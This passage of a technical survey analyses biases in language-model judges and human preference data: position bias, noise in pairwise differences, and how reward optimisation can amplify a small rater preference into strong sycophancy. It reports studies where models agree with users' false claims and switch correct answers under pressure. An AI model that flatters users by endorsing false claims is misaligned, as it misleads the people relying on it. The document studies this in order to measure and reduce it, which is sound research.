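In their remedy, PREPAIR, the judge writes a review of each answer without seeing the other, then reads both answers with both reviews and picks one. In one of their examples, a user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. Answer A lists nine applications, and answer B describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them directly, it chose A for its breadth. When it reviewed A alone, it wrote that the user had asked for one example and A had not settled on any. It then chose B.

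PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.05% to 54.23%. When the judge wrote the same two reviews while seeing both answers, its accuracy was only 37.62%, so the benefit came from reading each answer in isolation and not from writing more. With PREPAIR, GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly out of 319, and scoring the answers separately still worked better. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR left GPT-4o's accuracy about the same and lowered GPT-4o mini's by three points. The two reviews require two extra calls to the judge, although an evaluator who compares many answers can reuse the reviews.

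The paper gives two inconsistent figures for Llama 3.1 8B's side-by-side accuracy on the adversarial pairs. The main results give 48.59%, but a later breakdown by type of pair gives 61.44%, and the parts of that breakdown add up to its total. The model's accuracy with separate scores is also 61.44%. If the later figure is right, Llama 3.1 shows no harm from side-by-side judging, and PREPAIR's average relative improvement across six judges is about 19% instead of the reported 24%.

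### Newer judges

Both studies used judges that are now old. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They copied experiment designs from published machine learning papers and added one methodological flaw to each copy, such as a comparison that gives one method more tuning than the other. The typical edit changed 2% of the text, so the two versions had almost the same length and tone. The judges had to identify the sounder design.

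On 1,000 of these pairs, every model did worse when it scored the designs separately than when it compared them side by side, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 did best at separate scoring, with 68.8%. Coarseness is a weaker explanation here, since the scale ran from 0 to 100, the researchers averaged three scores for each design, and ties earned half credit. They had also removed pairs that some of the models could already solve side by side, which should have favoured separate scoring if it favoured either. When two texts are nearly identical, comparing them shows the judge where to look, whereas a judge with only one design has to find the flaw in about a thousand words.

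The newer judges still sometimes chose the flawed design because it was more specific, openly disclosed the questionable step, or followed common practice. In many of their explanations, they identified the flaw but treated it as acceptable, much as Jeong and colleagues had seen in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Giving the judges separate reviews of the two designs before the comparison improved their accuracy on the hard pairs, more for Opus 4.7 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The idea behind PREPAIR therefore still seems useful for recent models.

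Cruder biases, such as a preference for elaborate answers, have weakened. Xu and colleagues compared fifteen judges on answers in which they varied elaboration independently of the number of correct statements. The estimated bonus for elaboration was 1.78 log-odds units for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o mini, but 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus estimate comes from a single set of 30 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 penalised elaboration, with an estimate of −0.50.

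*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports something similar for 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was always below 0.011. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation combines the judge's preference for length with any real connection between length and quality, and the two could offset each other. The researchers also used a single prompt and switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

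None of this work repeats Tripathi and colleagues' experiment on a 2026 model. Ebadian and colleagues did not add flattery or confidence to the worse design, so their results don't show how much such distractors would mislead a strong judge comparing answers side by side. For now, the evidence favours side-by-side judging when the answers are similar in style, and reviewing each answer separately before comparing them when one may have been optimised to please the judge. The second case includes answers from a model in training, where even a small bias can be enlarged.

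### The order of the answers

Side-by-side judging introduces an error that separate scoring cannot have, a preference for the first or second answer because of its position. In *Split and Merge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) call a judge consistent if its verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. When they asked directly which answer was better, GPT-4 was consistent on 93% of pairs and Claude 2 on 28%. More recently, Zarei and colleagues had four judges choose between summaries with no ties allowed, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts.

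A model's position bias can differ between tests. GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where that answer won 21 of 29 questions, but it favoured the second of two summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026) and in the tests of Xu and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge* but had almost no preference in the tests of Xu and colleagues. An evaluator therefore has to measure position bias on the specific task and prompt being used.

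Repeating the same question does not reveal a bias toward one position. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs (0.992), although its share of verdicts for one position was 19 points from an even split.

Swapping the answers can reveal the bias, and under one condition removes it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model position as a constant in the log-odds. If Δ is the judge's preference for A apart from position, then

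log-odds of choosing A when A is first = Δ + p

log-odds of choosing A when A is second = Δ − p

The average of the two is Δ, so the position bonus has k = 0. The style bonus is part of Δ and moves with the answer when the answers trade places, so it keeps k = 1. Xu and colleagues saw this with their biased judges. Combining the verdicts from both orders by majority vote left the share of the best answers they found at 61%, while correcting for elaboration raised it to 85%.

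The cancellation is exact only for log-odds. Many evaluators average win rates instead, which distorts the size of the lead. If A's true lead Δ is 1 and the position bias p is 2, A wins 95% of the time when shown first and 27% when shown second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45. A true lead of 2 shrinks to 1.05. The order is still right, but the gaps no longer add up, because two true leads of 1 now sum to 0.90 instead of 1.05. Cai and colleagues show that, in general, no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits averaged win rates. They recommend estimating p for each judge. In principle, this doesn't require showing every pair in both orders, as long as the comparisons connect all the answers and at least one pair appears both ways.

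Evaluators who see only a judge's verdicts often show it each pair of answers in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and otherwise call a tie. Suppose the favoured position adds two units to an answer's score and the judge always picks the higher total. Any lead below two units then becomes a tie, even if it reflects a real difference in quality. A lead above two units produces the same verdict in both orders, even if it comes entirely from a three-unit bonus for flattery. Consistency across orders is therefore no evidence against stylistic bias.

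A small bonus for an answer's position rarely decides a comparison with a clear winner, but it can decide many close ones. This helps to explain why a judge can look unbiased on one benchmark and not on another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split on MT-Bench. On the nearly identical designs used by Ebadian and colleagues, it chose correctly in 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one order for about 46%.

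If position changes how the judge reads the answers, swapping no longer removes it completely. Suppose that the first answer gets the usual bonus p and also an extra v for each unit of assertiveness, perhaps because a confident opening colours everything after it. The log-odds for A are then Δ + p + v · f(A) when A is first and Δ − p − v · f(B) when B is first. Their average is

Δ + v · (f(A) − f(B)) / 2

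The constant p has gone, but half of the extra bonus for assertiveness remains, on top of any that Δ already contained.

Ebadian and colleagues found signs that position affects how judges read a pair of designs. They looked only at pairs that a judge got right in both orders. When the sound design came second, several models, especially the Claude Opus models, reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length before reaching the same verdict. In other cases the reasoning reversed. In one order, a judge called it a red flag that the flawed design excluded certain failures. In the other order, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study.

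## Random noise when the two sides are nearly alike

Length, flattery and position push a judge's verdict in a consistent direction, but random noise can push each mark up or down. If a rater happens to mark one answer a little high and the other a little low, subtracting the marks adds the two errors together. The difference can therefore be noisier than either mark, even after every shared error has cancelled.

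### The variance of a difference

Let σ1 and σ2 be the standard deviations of the noise in the two marks, and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. Noise averages to zero, so its variance is the average of its square. Expanding the square gives

average of (e(A) − e(B))² = σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2

If both marks are equally noisy, this becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the coefficient k from the opening section is √(2(1 − ρ)). It is 1.41 when the errors are independent, 1 when they correlate at 0.5, and 0.45 when they correlate at 0.9. Subtraction reduces noise only if the correlation is above 0.5. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) gives the same rule for changes in survey answers. Evaluators also use the formula to find the standard error when they compare two test scores.

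Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), put this formula at the centre of his theory. He described two influences on ρ. The generous mood mentioned earlier makes the errors correlate positively. Contrast lowers the correlation, because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. If contrast lowered ρ to −0.3, k would rise to 1.61. Thurstone thought contrast was slight for complicated things such as handwriting, and for these he considered it safe to set ρ to zero.

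### Real differences shrink too

Even when subtraction reduces the noise, it may reduce the real differences by more. Two drafts by the same writer are usually of similar quality, so most of what a rater could measure in either draft cancels out when we compare them.

Let σx² be the variance of the true quantity and ρx its correlation between the two sides, and let σu² and ρu be the same for the noise. If the noise is unrelated to the truth, the share of the observed variance that is real is

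for single measurements: σx² / (σx² + σu²)

for differences: σx²(1 − ρx) / [σx²(1 − ρx) + σu²(1 − ρu)]

Statisticians call this share the reliability. Suppose σx² is 1, σu² is 0.25 and ρx is 0.9.

| Measurement | Real variance | Noise variance | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Difference, independent noise | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Difference, noise correlated at 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
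| Difference, noise correlated at 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.89 |

With a noise correlation of 0.70, the difference contains less noise than a single measurement but is still less reliable. Differencing improves reliability only if the errors on the two sides are more strongly correlated than the true values (ρu > ρx).

If we use a noisy measure to predict an outcome, the estimated effect shrinks to the true effect multiplied by the measure's reliability. Statisticians call this attenuation. In the example, a true effect of 1 would appear as 0.80 in single measurements and as 0.29 in differences with independent noise. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this tendency to underestimate effects the "Iron Law of Econometrics".

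### A puzzle about jobs and output

Economists ran into this problem when they began to follow the same firms or people over several years. With this panel data, they could subtract one year's figures from the next, which removes any lasting difference between firms, such as a permanently higher wage. But the effects they estimated this way were often implausibly small.

In standard theory, a firm that produces 1% more should need at least 1% more workers if nothing else changes, but economists kept finding smaller increases. *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (Griliches and Hausman, 1986) examined this well-known discrepancy using data on 1,242 American manufacturers from 1972 to 1977. The estimates varied widely depending on which subtraction was used.

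| Comparison | Variance of log output | Extra workers per 1% of extra output |
|---|---|---|
| Levels, no subtraction | 2.265 | 0.966% |
| Changes over one year | 0.0246 | 0.480% |
| Changes over the whole period | 0.1359 | 0.731% |

Griliches and Hausman suggested that firms hire for the output they expect, so temporary ups and downs in actual output act as noise when it is used to measure expected output. They put the variance of this noise at about 0.006, less than 0.3% of the variance in output levels. A one-year change contains the noise of both years, so its noise variance is 0.012, about half of its total variance. A change over the whole period has the same noise variance, but expected output has had longer to move, so noise makes up only about 9% of the total.

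Because different gaps between years shrink the estimate by different amounts, a researcher can work backwards to the true effect. If the noise is independent from year to year, then

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − 2σu² / variance of the change)

The two rows of changes in the table give two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives a true effect of about 0.79 and a noise variance of about 0.005. Griliches and Hausman's fuller estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 1.4, depending on what they assumed about the noise, and their tests rejected the assumption of independence. One possible reading they offered is that allowing for noise raises the effect from about 0.5 to about 0.9 in most years. Noise therefore explains a good part of the puzzle, but we cannot tell from these data how much.

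### When people repeat their mistakes

Many economists concluded that changes in survey data were mostly noise. Bound and Krueger (1989) tested this for earnings in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*. They compared the pay that American heads of household reported in a government survey for 1976 and 1977 with what employers had reported to Social Security.

People's errors in the two years correlated at 0.40 for men and 0.10 for women, so differencing cancelled some of the error. When Bound and Krueger took differences, the share of the variance due to true earnings fell from 0.82 to 0.65 for men and from 0.92 to 0.81 for women. If the errors had been independent with the same variances, the men's figure would have been about 0.53. Differencing still made the data less reliable, as the formula predicts, because men's true earnings correlated at about 0.78, well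 above the correlation of their errors.

The errors also violated the assumption that noise is unrelated to the true value. Men with high earnings tended to understate them and men with low earnings to overstate them, so reported gaps tended to be smaller than the real ones. Allowing for this raised the reliability of changes to 0.78 for men and 0.85 for women. Bound and Krueger concluded that the changes contained "more news than noise". Their sample may make the survey look somewhat more accurate than it was, since it left out people whose answers about age, sex, race or education did not match between sources.

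Bound, Brown and colleagues found a much worse case in hourly pay when they checked survey answers from workers at a large manufacturer against the company's records. Errors made up between 15% and 30% of the variance in reported annual earnings. To get hourly pay, they divided each worker's reported earnings by reported hours, which is subtraction in logarithms. True earnings and true hours correlated at 0.86 or more, because people who work more hours earn more, so most of the real variation cancelled. The errors in the two answers correlated at only 0.41 in one year and −0.17 in the other. Error made up about two-thirds of the variation in hourly pay and more than 80% of the variation in its change over four years.

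Subtraction may still be worth the extra noise if it removes a larger systematic error, so Bound and colleagues did not conclude that researchers should avoid differences. But they could find no simple general rule for when subtraction is worth it.

### Siblings and twins

Medical researchers face the same choice when they compare siblings. Suppose people who drink heavily are more often depressed. Drinking might cause depression, or a difficult childhood might cause both. Comparing a heavy drinker with a sibling who drinks less removes the effect of whatever they share, including much of their upbringing and, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Identical twins share all of these genes. If the association disappears within pairs, researchers usually attribute it to a shared family cause.

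Random measurement error can produce the same pattern. In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) simulated families in which an exposure caused an outcome and there was no family-wide cause, then added random error to the measured exposure. If 70% of the variance in measured exposure is real and siblings' measurements correlate at 0.4, the formula gives a reliability of 50% within pairs. With these values and samples of 2,000 pairs, about 90% of the simulated studies wrongly found a family-wide cause at the 5% significance level. If the measure is only 60% reliable and siblings correlate at 0.6 on it, their true exposures are identical and every measured difference is noise, so the estimated effect is zero whatever the real effect is.

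Causes that siblings do not share create a second problem. Suppose that losing a job increases both drinking and depression, but the researcher has no record of job losses, and siblings often lose jobs at different times. *Sibling comparison designs* (Frisell, Öberg and colleagues, 2012) showed that if siblings are less alike in such a cause than in the exposure, comparing them always makes the bias worse.

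We can derive the condition in a simple case. Let C be the unrecorded cause, and suppose that

outcome = β · exposure + γ · C

exposure = a · C + other influences

where the other influences are unrelated to either sibling's C. Among unrelated people, the estimated effect exceeds β by γ times the covariance of the exposure with C, divided by the variance of the exposure. Taking differences between siblings multiplies the covariance by 2(1 − ρC) and the variance by 2(1 − ρX), where ρC and ρX are the siblings' correlations in the cause and the exposure. Hence

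bias within pairs = bias among unrelated people × (1 − ρC) / (1 − ρX)

The bias doubles if siblings correlate at 0.6 in drinking and 0.2 in job loss, and stays the same if they correlate at 0.6 in both. It disappears only when ρC is 1, meaning that the whole family shares the cause. Adjusting for a measured variable related to the missing cause reduces the bias, according to *Co-Twin Control Models*, a conference abstract that builds on this work.

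Close matching also leaves fewer useful pairs. Pettersson, Larsson and colleagues followed almost two million Swedish twins and siblings in *Associations Between General and Specific Psychopathology Factors and 10-Year Clinically Relevant Outcomes* (2023). Within pairs of non-identical twins, a general tendency towards mental health problems predicted all seven later outcomes, including overdoses and criminality. Within identical pairs, it clearly predicted only three. The odds ratios for the other four averaged 1.17, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.83. Genes could explain the drop from the average of 1.65 for non-identical twins, but so could random noise, since the interval includes 1.65. The study had only 5,732 identical pairs, and a pair is informative only if its members differ in both the exposure and the outcome.

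### Wrong labels on close pairs

A preference pair has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 units, and a rater judges the quality of each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. If the two errors are independent, the perceived gap has a standard deviation of 1.41. The rater chooses the worse answer when the perceived gap falls below zero, which happens 36% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.45 and the rater chooses the worse answer only 13% of the time.

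| True gap | Wrong labels, independent noise | Noise correlated at 0.5 | Noise correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 46% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 31% | 13% |
| 1 | 24% | 16% | 1% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the noise as much as averaging ten independent pairs of marks. If raters only vote for one answer instead of marking both, reaching the same 13% takes a majority of about 15 independent votes. As the answers become more alike, the number of judgments needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them, so a gap of 0.1 needs about 25 times as many judgments as a gap of 0.5.

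Real preference data show the expected pattern. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, groups test pairs by how strongly the human rater preferred one answer. Reward models agreed with raters most often on pairs marked "significantly better" and less often as the answers became more similar. The reward models' own limits may explain some of that decline, because disagreement alone does not show whether the rater or the model was wrong.

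More data can make up for a lot of noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which simulated noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, close to the 36% in the example. The results still followed the same scaling trend, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory also predicts this trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

Label errors may do the least harm where they are most likely, on pairs of nearly equal quality. If the task is to choose one of two answers whose quality differs by 0.1 units, a mistake lowers quality by only 0.1 units. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a related case, with labels that record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Each label compares two differences and so depends on four answers. Performance fell as the researchers reversed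 more labels at random, but the method still performed well when they mainly reversed labels comparing preferences of similar strength. The experiments may not have reversed equal numbers of labels, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Small gaps and noisy prompts look the same

Suppose 64% of raters prefer A. We can't work out the true gap from the votes alone, because it also depends on the noise. The gap is about 0.5 if the noise on the two sides is independent with standard deviation 1, but only about 0.16 if that noise is correlated at 0.9.

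Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, express this by adding a noise scale q(x) for each prompt to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(x,A) − r(x,B)) / q(x))

Doubling both the rewards and the noise scale q(x) leaves every choice probability unchanged, so only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise can be determined from raters' choices. A vague prompt on which raters guess can produce the same votes as a clear prompt with two almost equally good answers. Standard DPO uses one noise scale for all prompts, so it treats both cases as small reward gaps.

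Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer adds information, but Khorasani and colleagues prove that even knowing the strength exactly is not enough to separate the gap from the noise when a prompt has only one pair. Most prompts in their training data had only one, so they pooled all the data and estimated the noise scale from features of the prompts. They cautioned that this estimate might absorb other errors. Their best method won 68% and 65% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of prompts, according to a reward model. Because the method also corrected for answer length and used the strength of preferences, these figures do not show how much the noise scale contributed.

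Perceptual noise mostly reverses labels on close pairs, whereas misclicks mostly distort the estimates for pairs with an obvious winner. Hausman notes that random error in an outcome does not bias an ordinary linear regression, but reversed yes-or-no outcomes do bias models such as logistic regression, sometimes noticeably at an error rate of only 2%. If raters click the wrong button 2% of the time, regardless of the answers, a true lead of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale appears as 0.95, and a true lead of 5 appears as 3.6. Hausman describes a correction that estimates the rate of reversals together with the model's other parameters, provided that the two error rates (yes recorded as no, and no recorded as yes) add up to less than 1.

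### Trading bias for noise

Developers can reduce a stylistic bias by comparing answers of similar length and tone. For example, in one pair, A is better by 2 units, but B is much longer and raters give it a bonus of 2.5 for length. In another pair, the answers have the same length, but A is better by only 0.5. Each answer's score again has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Mismatched pair | Matched pair |
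|---|---|---|
| True lead of A | 2 | 0.5 |
| Length bonus for B | 2.5 | 0 |
| One rater chooses the worse answer | 64% | 36% |
| The majority of 101 raters chooses it | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Extra raters average out the noise in the matched pair, but in the mismatched pair they make the wrong verdict almost certain. This is the argument for accepting noise in exchange for less bias, as long as the developer can afford the additional judgments and the raters' errors are independent. Developers often collect one label per pair and let training average over many pairs, which works the same way if the noise differs from pair to pair. Experiments with weak teachers are needed to find how wide a gap must be before widening it further stops helping training.

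Whether matching helps depends on what the developer matches. Two answers can be close in quality and still differ in tone, like siblings who drink similar amounts when only one has lost a job. Matching them on quality reduces the signal but leaves the bias at full size. If the quality gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5 while the worse answer keeps a bonus of 1 for its confident tone, the average rater switches from preferring the better answer to preferring the worse one. A useful pair differs widely in quality but is closely matched in the features that raters wrongly reward.

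Scores for very similar texts can also have very similar noise. If a judge sees two texts together and misreads a paragraph they share, it will probably misread it in both, and the error cancels. If it scores them on separate occasions, it may misread the paragraph in only one of them. This may partly explain why side-by-side judging was more accurate on the nearly identical experiment designs of Ebadian and colleagues.

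## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in preferences

Collecting more judgments averages out random noise, but not a bias that most raters share. Developers then fit a reward model to the judgments, which turns the bias into reward, and train a language model to earn that reward. Shapira and colleagues work through both steps for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false claim that a user has made or implied. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and suggests that the answer is yes. An agreeing answer confirms this, and a correcting answer explains that muscle does not turn into fat.

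### Which pairs can teach agreement

If two answers both repeat the user's mistake, like the two about the Great Wall, comparing them can't show whether a rater prefers agreement to correction. The same is true of two answers that both correct the mistake. Only a pair with one answer of each kind can train the reward model to score one kind above the other.

Shapira and colleagues therefore measure bias with a *mixed-pair statistic*. For each mixed pair that the before model could produce, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs:

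B(x) = average of log[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, each of these log-odds is a difference between two rewards. B(x) then equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. When raters prefer agreement 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward gap is about 0.5.

The share of mixed comparisons that agreeing answers win does not determine the sign of B. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers each win 70% of their mixed comparisons, and the other 10% are so absurd that raters choose them in only one comparison in 10,000. Agreeing answers win 63% of mixed comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 9.21, or about −0.16, so the reward model will give agreement a lower average reward than correction.

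If real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, B and the fitted reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. They also prove that a large enough B rules this out. If all the real and fitted choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are wrong by ε on average in mixed pairs, the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the fitted reward is certain to favour agreement whenever B is above about 0.22.

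### From reward to behaviour

Let g be any feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The penalised solution from the opening section multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, exp(r/β), and divides by the average weight, Z(x). So the after model's average of g is the before model's average of g times the weight, divided by Z(x). Subtracting the before model's average of g gives the covariance theorem:

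change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

The covariance is computed over the before model's answers, so a feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in high-weight answers, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

For a feature that is either present or absent, let p be the before model's probability of agreeing. Let m1 be the average weight of agreeing answers and m0 that of correcting answers. The theorem becomes

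change in the probability of agreeing = p · (1 − p) · (m1 − m0) / Z(x)

which is the same as multiplying the odds of agreeing by m1/m0.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a false claim, and agreement earns 0.5 more reward. The odds of agreeing start at 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. With β = 0.1, training multiplies them by exp(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148. The odds rise to 64, so the model now agrees about 98% of the time. The raters whose preferences produced this reward preferred agreement only 62% of the time. A model that agreed half the time before training would match that rate with β = 1, and smaller values of β would exaggerate the raters' preference.

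This calculation assumes that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and that all correcting answers do too. The factor is still e^5 if rewards vary in the same way within both groups, but a few extreme rewards in one group can reverse the result. For example, suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 90% of correcting answers earn 0 and 10% earn 2. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.2, and with β = 1 it rises from 30% to 42%. With β = 0.2 it falls to 3%, because the rare correcting answers that earn 2 get very large weights. Agreement drops below its original 30% when β is less than about 0.46. Similarly, a few exceptionally flattering answers can make agreement more common even when correction earns more on average.

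Extreme rewards matter much less under weak optimisation. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the probability of agreeing is approximately

p · (1 − p) · (average reward gap) / β

In the first example with β = 1, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, to 40.5%, and the exact answer is 41.4%. With β = 0.1, it would give an impossible 135%. In this setting, the sign of the reward gap alone determines the direction of the change. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, B(x) gives that sign, so the raters' choices in mixed pairs predict whether training will raise or lower agreement.

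### How certain a model has to be

The factor p · (1 − p) keeps the effect of a bonus small when a model almost never agrees with the false claim, but how small p has to be for this to hold depends on β. The table shows the effect of the same bonus of 0.5 on models that start with different probabilities of agreeing.

| Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 98% |
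| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.027% | 1.5% |

A model that initially corrects the user 99% of the time is safe under weak optimisation, but with β = 0.1 it ends up agreeing with the user more often than not.

When the before model very strongly favours one answer, its certainty can also override the raters' preferences, and training can discard the minority answer almost entirely. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and reports it in experiments with Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B.

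The relevant certainty is the model's after the user has spoken, which can be much lower than its certainty when asked the question alone. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, asked 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions and, after each answer, had the user suggest a wrong option. They sorted each model's correct answers by how firmly it held them when nobody objected. In the most firmly held fifth, every version of OLMo 2 that had been through instruction or preference training switched to the user's option every time, while Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter. Knowing the answer does little to stop a model like OLMo 2 from switching, because p is already close to 1 in this kind of conversation.

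### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, the other N − 1 answers must all score lower, so selection multiplies the probability of y by N · U(y)^(N−1), ignoring ties. Shapira and colleagues use this to prove a second covariance formula:

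change in the average of g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This formula describes the procedure exactly, unlike the one for training. Increasing N has a similar effect to lowering β, since both favour the answers with the highest rewards.

However, selection uses only the order of the rewards. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the developer gets a correcting answer only when all N answers are correcting, and in the example the probability of this is 0.7^N. Agreement then rises from 30% to 76% with N = 4 and to 99.7% with N = 16, even if the reward gap is only 0.001. The rise is slower if the rewards overlap. If rewards in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average, agreement reaches 36% with N = 2 and 50% with N = 16.

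We can compare the effects of N and β by measuring how far the result is from the before model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a known upper limit for the Kullback–Leibler divergence under best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 for N = 16. In the training example with β = 0.1, the divergence is only 1.11, although agreement rose from 30% to 98%. One behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the overall distance from the before model is modest. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) explains that the divergence penalty limits how far training moves a model, while the reward alone determines the direction.

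### Measuring the bias in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions. The user either suggested an answer or challenged the one the model had just given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, a similar share for each reward model.

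So the rewards favoured correction on most prompts. Even the 30–40% may not measure a preference for agreement alone, because the instruction to support the user probably also made the answers warmer and more confident, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Their list of prompt types also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer, where agreeing is not an error. The reward models were small, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

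The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the average reward gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others. We would expect some link, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the best-of-N answers. The result is still useful because it shows that a tilt measured on answers written to order also held for answers that another model wrote freely.

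### What happens in actual training

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how a biased signal can enter training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic. Because OpenAI made all the changes at once, the case does not show how much the ratings contributed.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias in three large collections of human preferences. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other.

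| Collection | More agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% |

They describe this preference as weak, and it is partly legitimate, because many of the users' claims were valid. But even a weak preference can matter. The ratio of 35.5 to 24.9 is a log-odds of about 0.355. If B had that value for a false claim, β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by about 35.

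The collections differ most when agreeing with the user is wrong. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap between the two columns was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. Chatbot Arena's large gap fits this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own questions, but the collections differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test.

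Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how a bias grew during training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a language-model judge reward sycophancy. For each value they trained Llama 3.2 3B twice, once with a judge that emphasised the value and once with a judge that emphasised its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two versions averaged 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The gap was still widening when training ended, as the theory predicts, but it was far smaller than the jump from 30% to 98% in the example. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative.

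Results from full training pipelines are also mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. Some of those examples came from models that had already been through preference training, so fine-tuning on them may have passed on the effects of that training.

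These results do not contradict the covariance theorem, which predicts that agreement will rise only under certain conditions. If rewards favour correction on most prompts, as in the measurements by Shapira and colleagues, average agreement can easily fall. But the results count against treating preference training as the main source of sycophancy in every model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already found that the effect depends on the kind of sycophancy. In a model with 52 billion parameters, reinforcement learning increased sycophantic feedback and sycophantic answers to factual questions, but had no clear effect on how often the model repeated users' errors.

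Benchmark scores can also obscure what has changed in a model. Yao and colleagues distinguish how far a user's claim shifts a model's log-odds from the correct answer's initial lead. Post-training increased this lead by a factor of two to twenty. A model can therefore change its answer less often after post-training even if the user's claim shifts its log-odds just as much as before.

### A penalty for agreement

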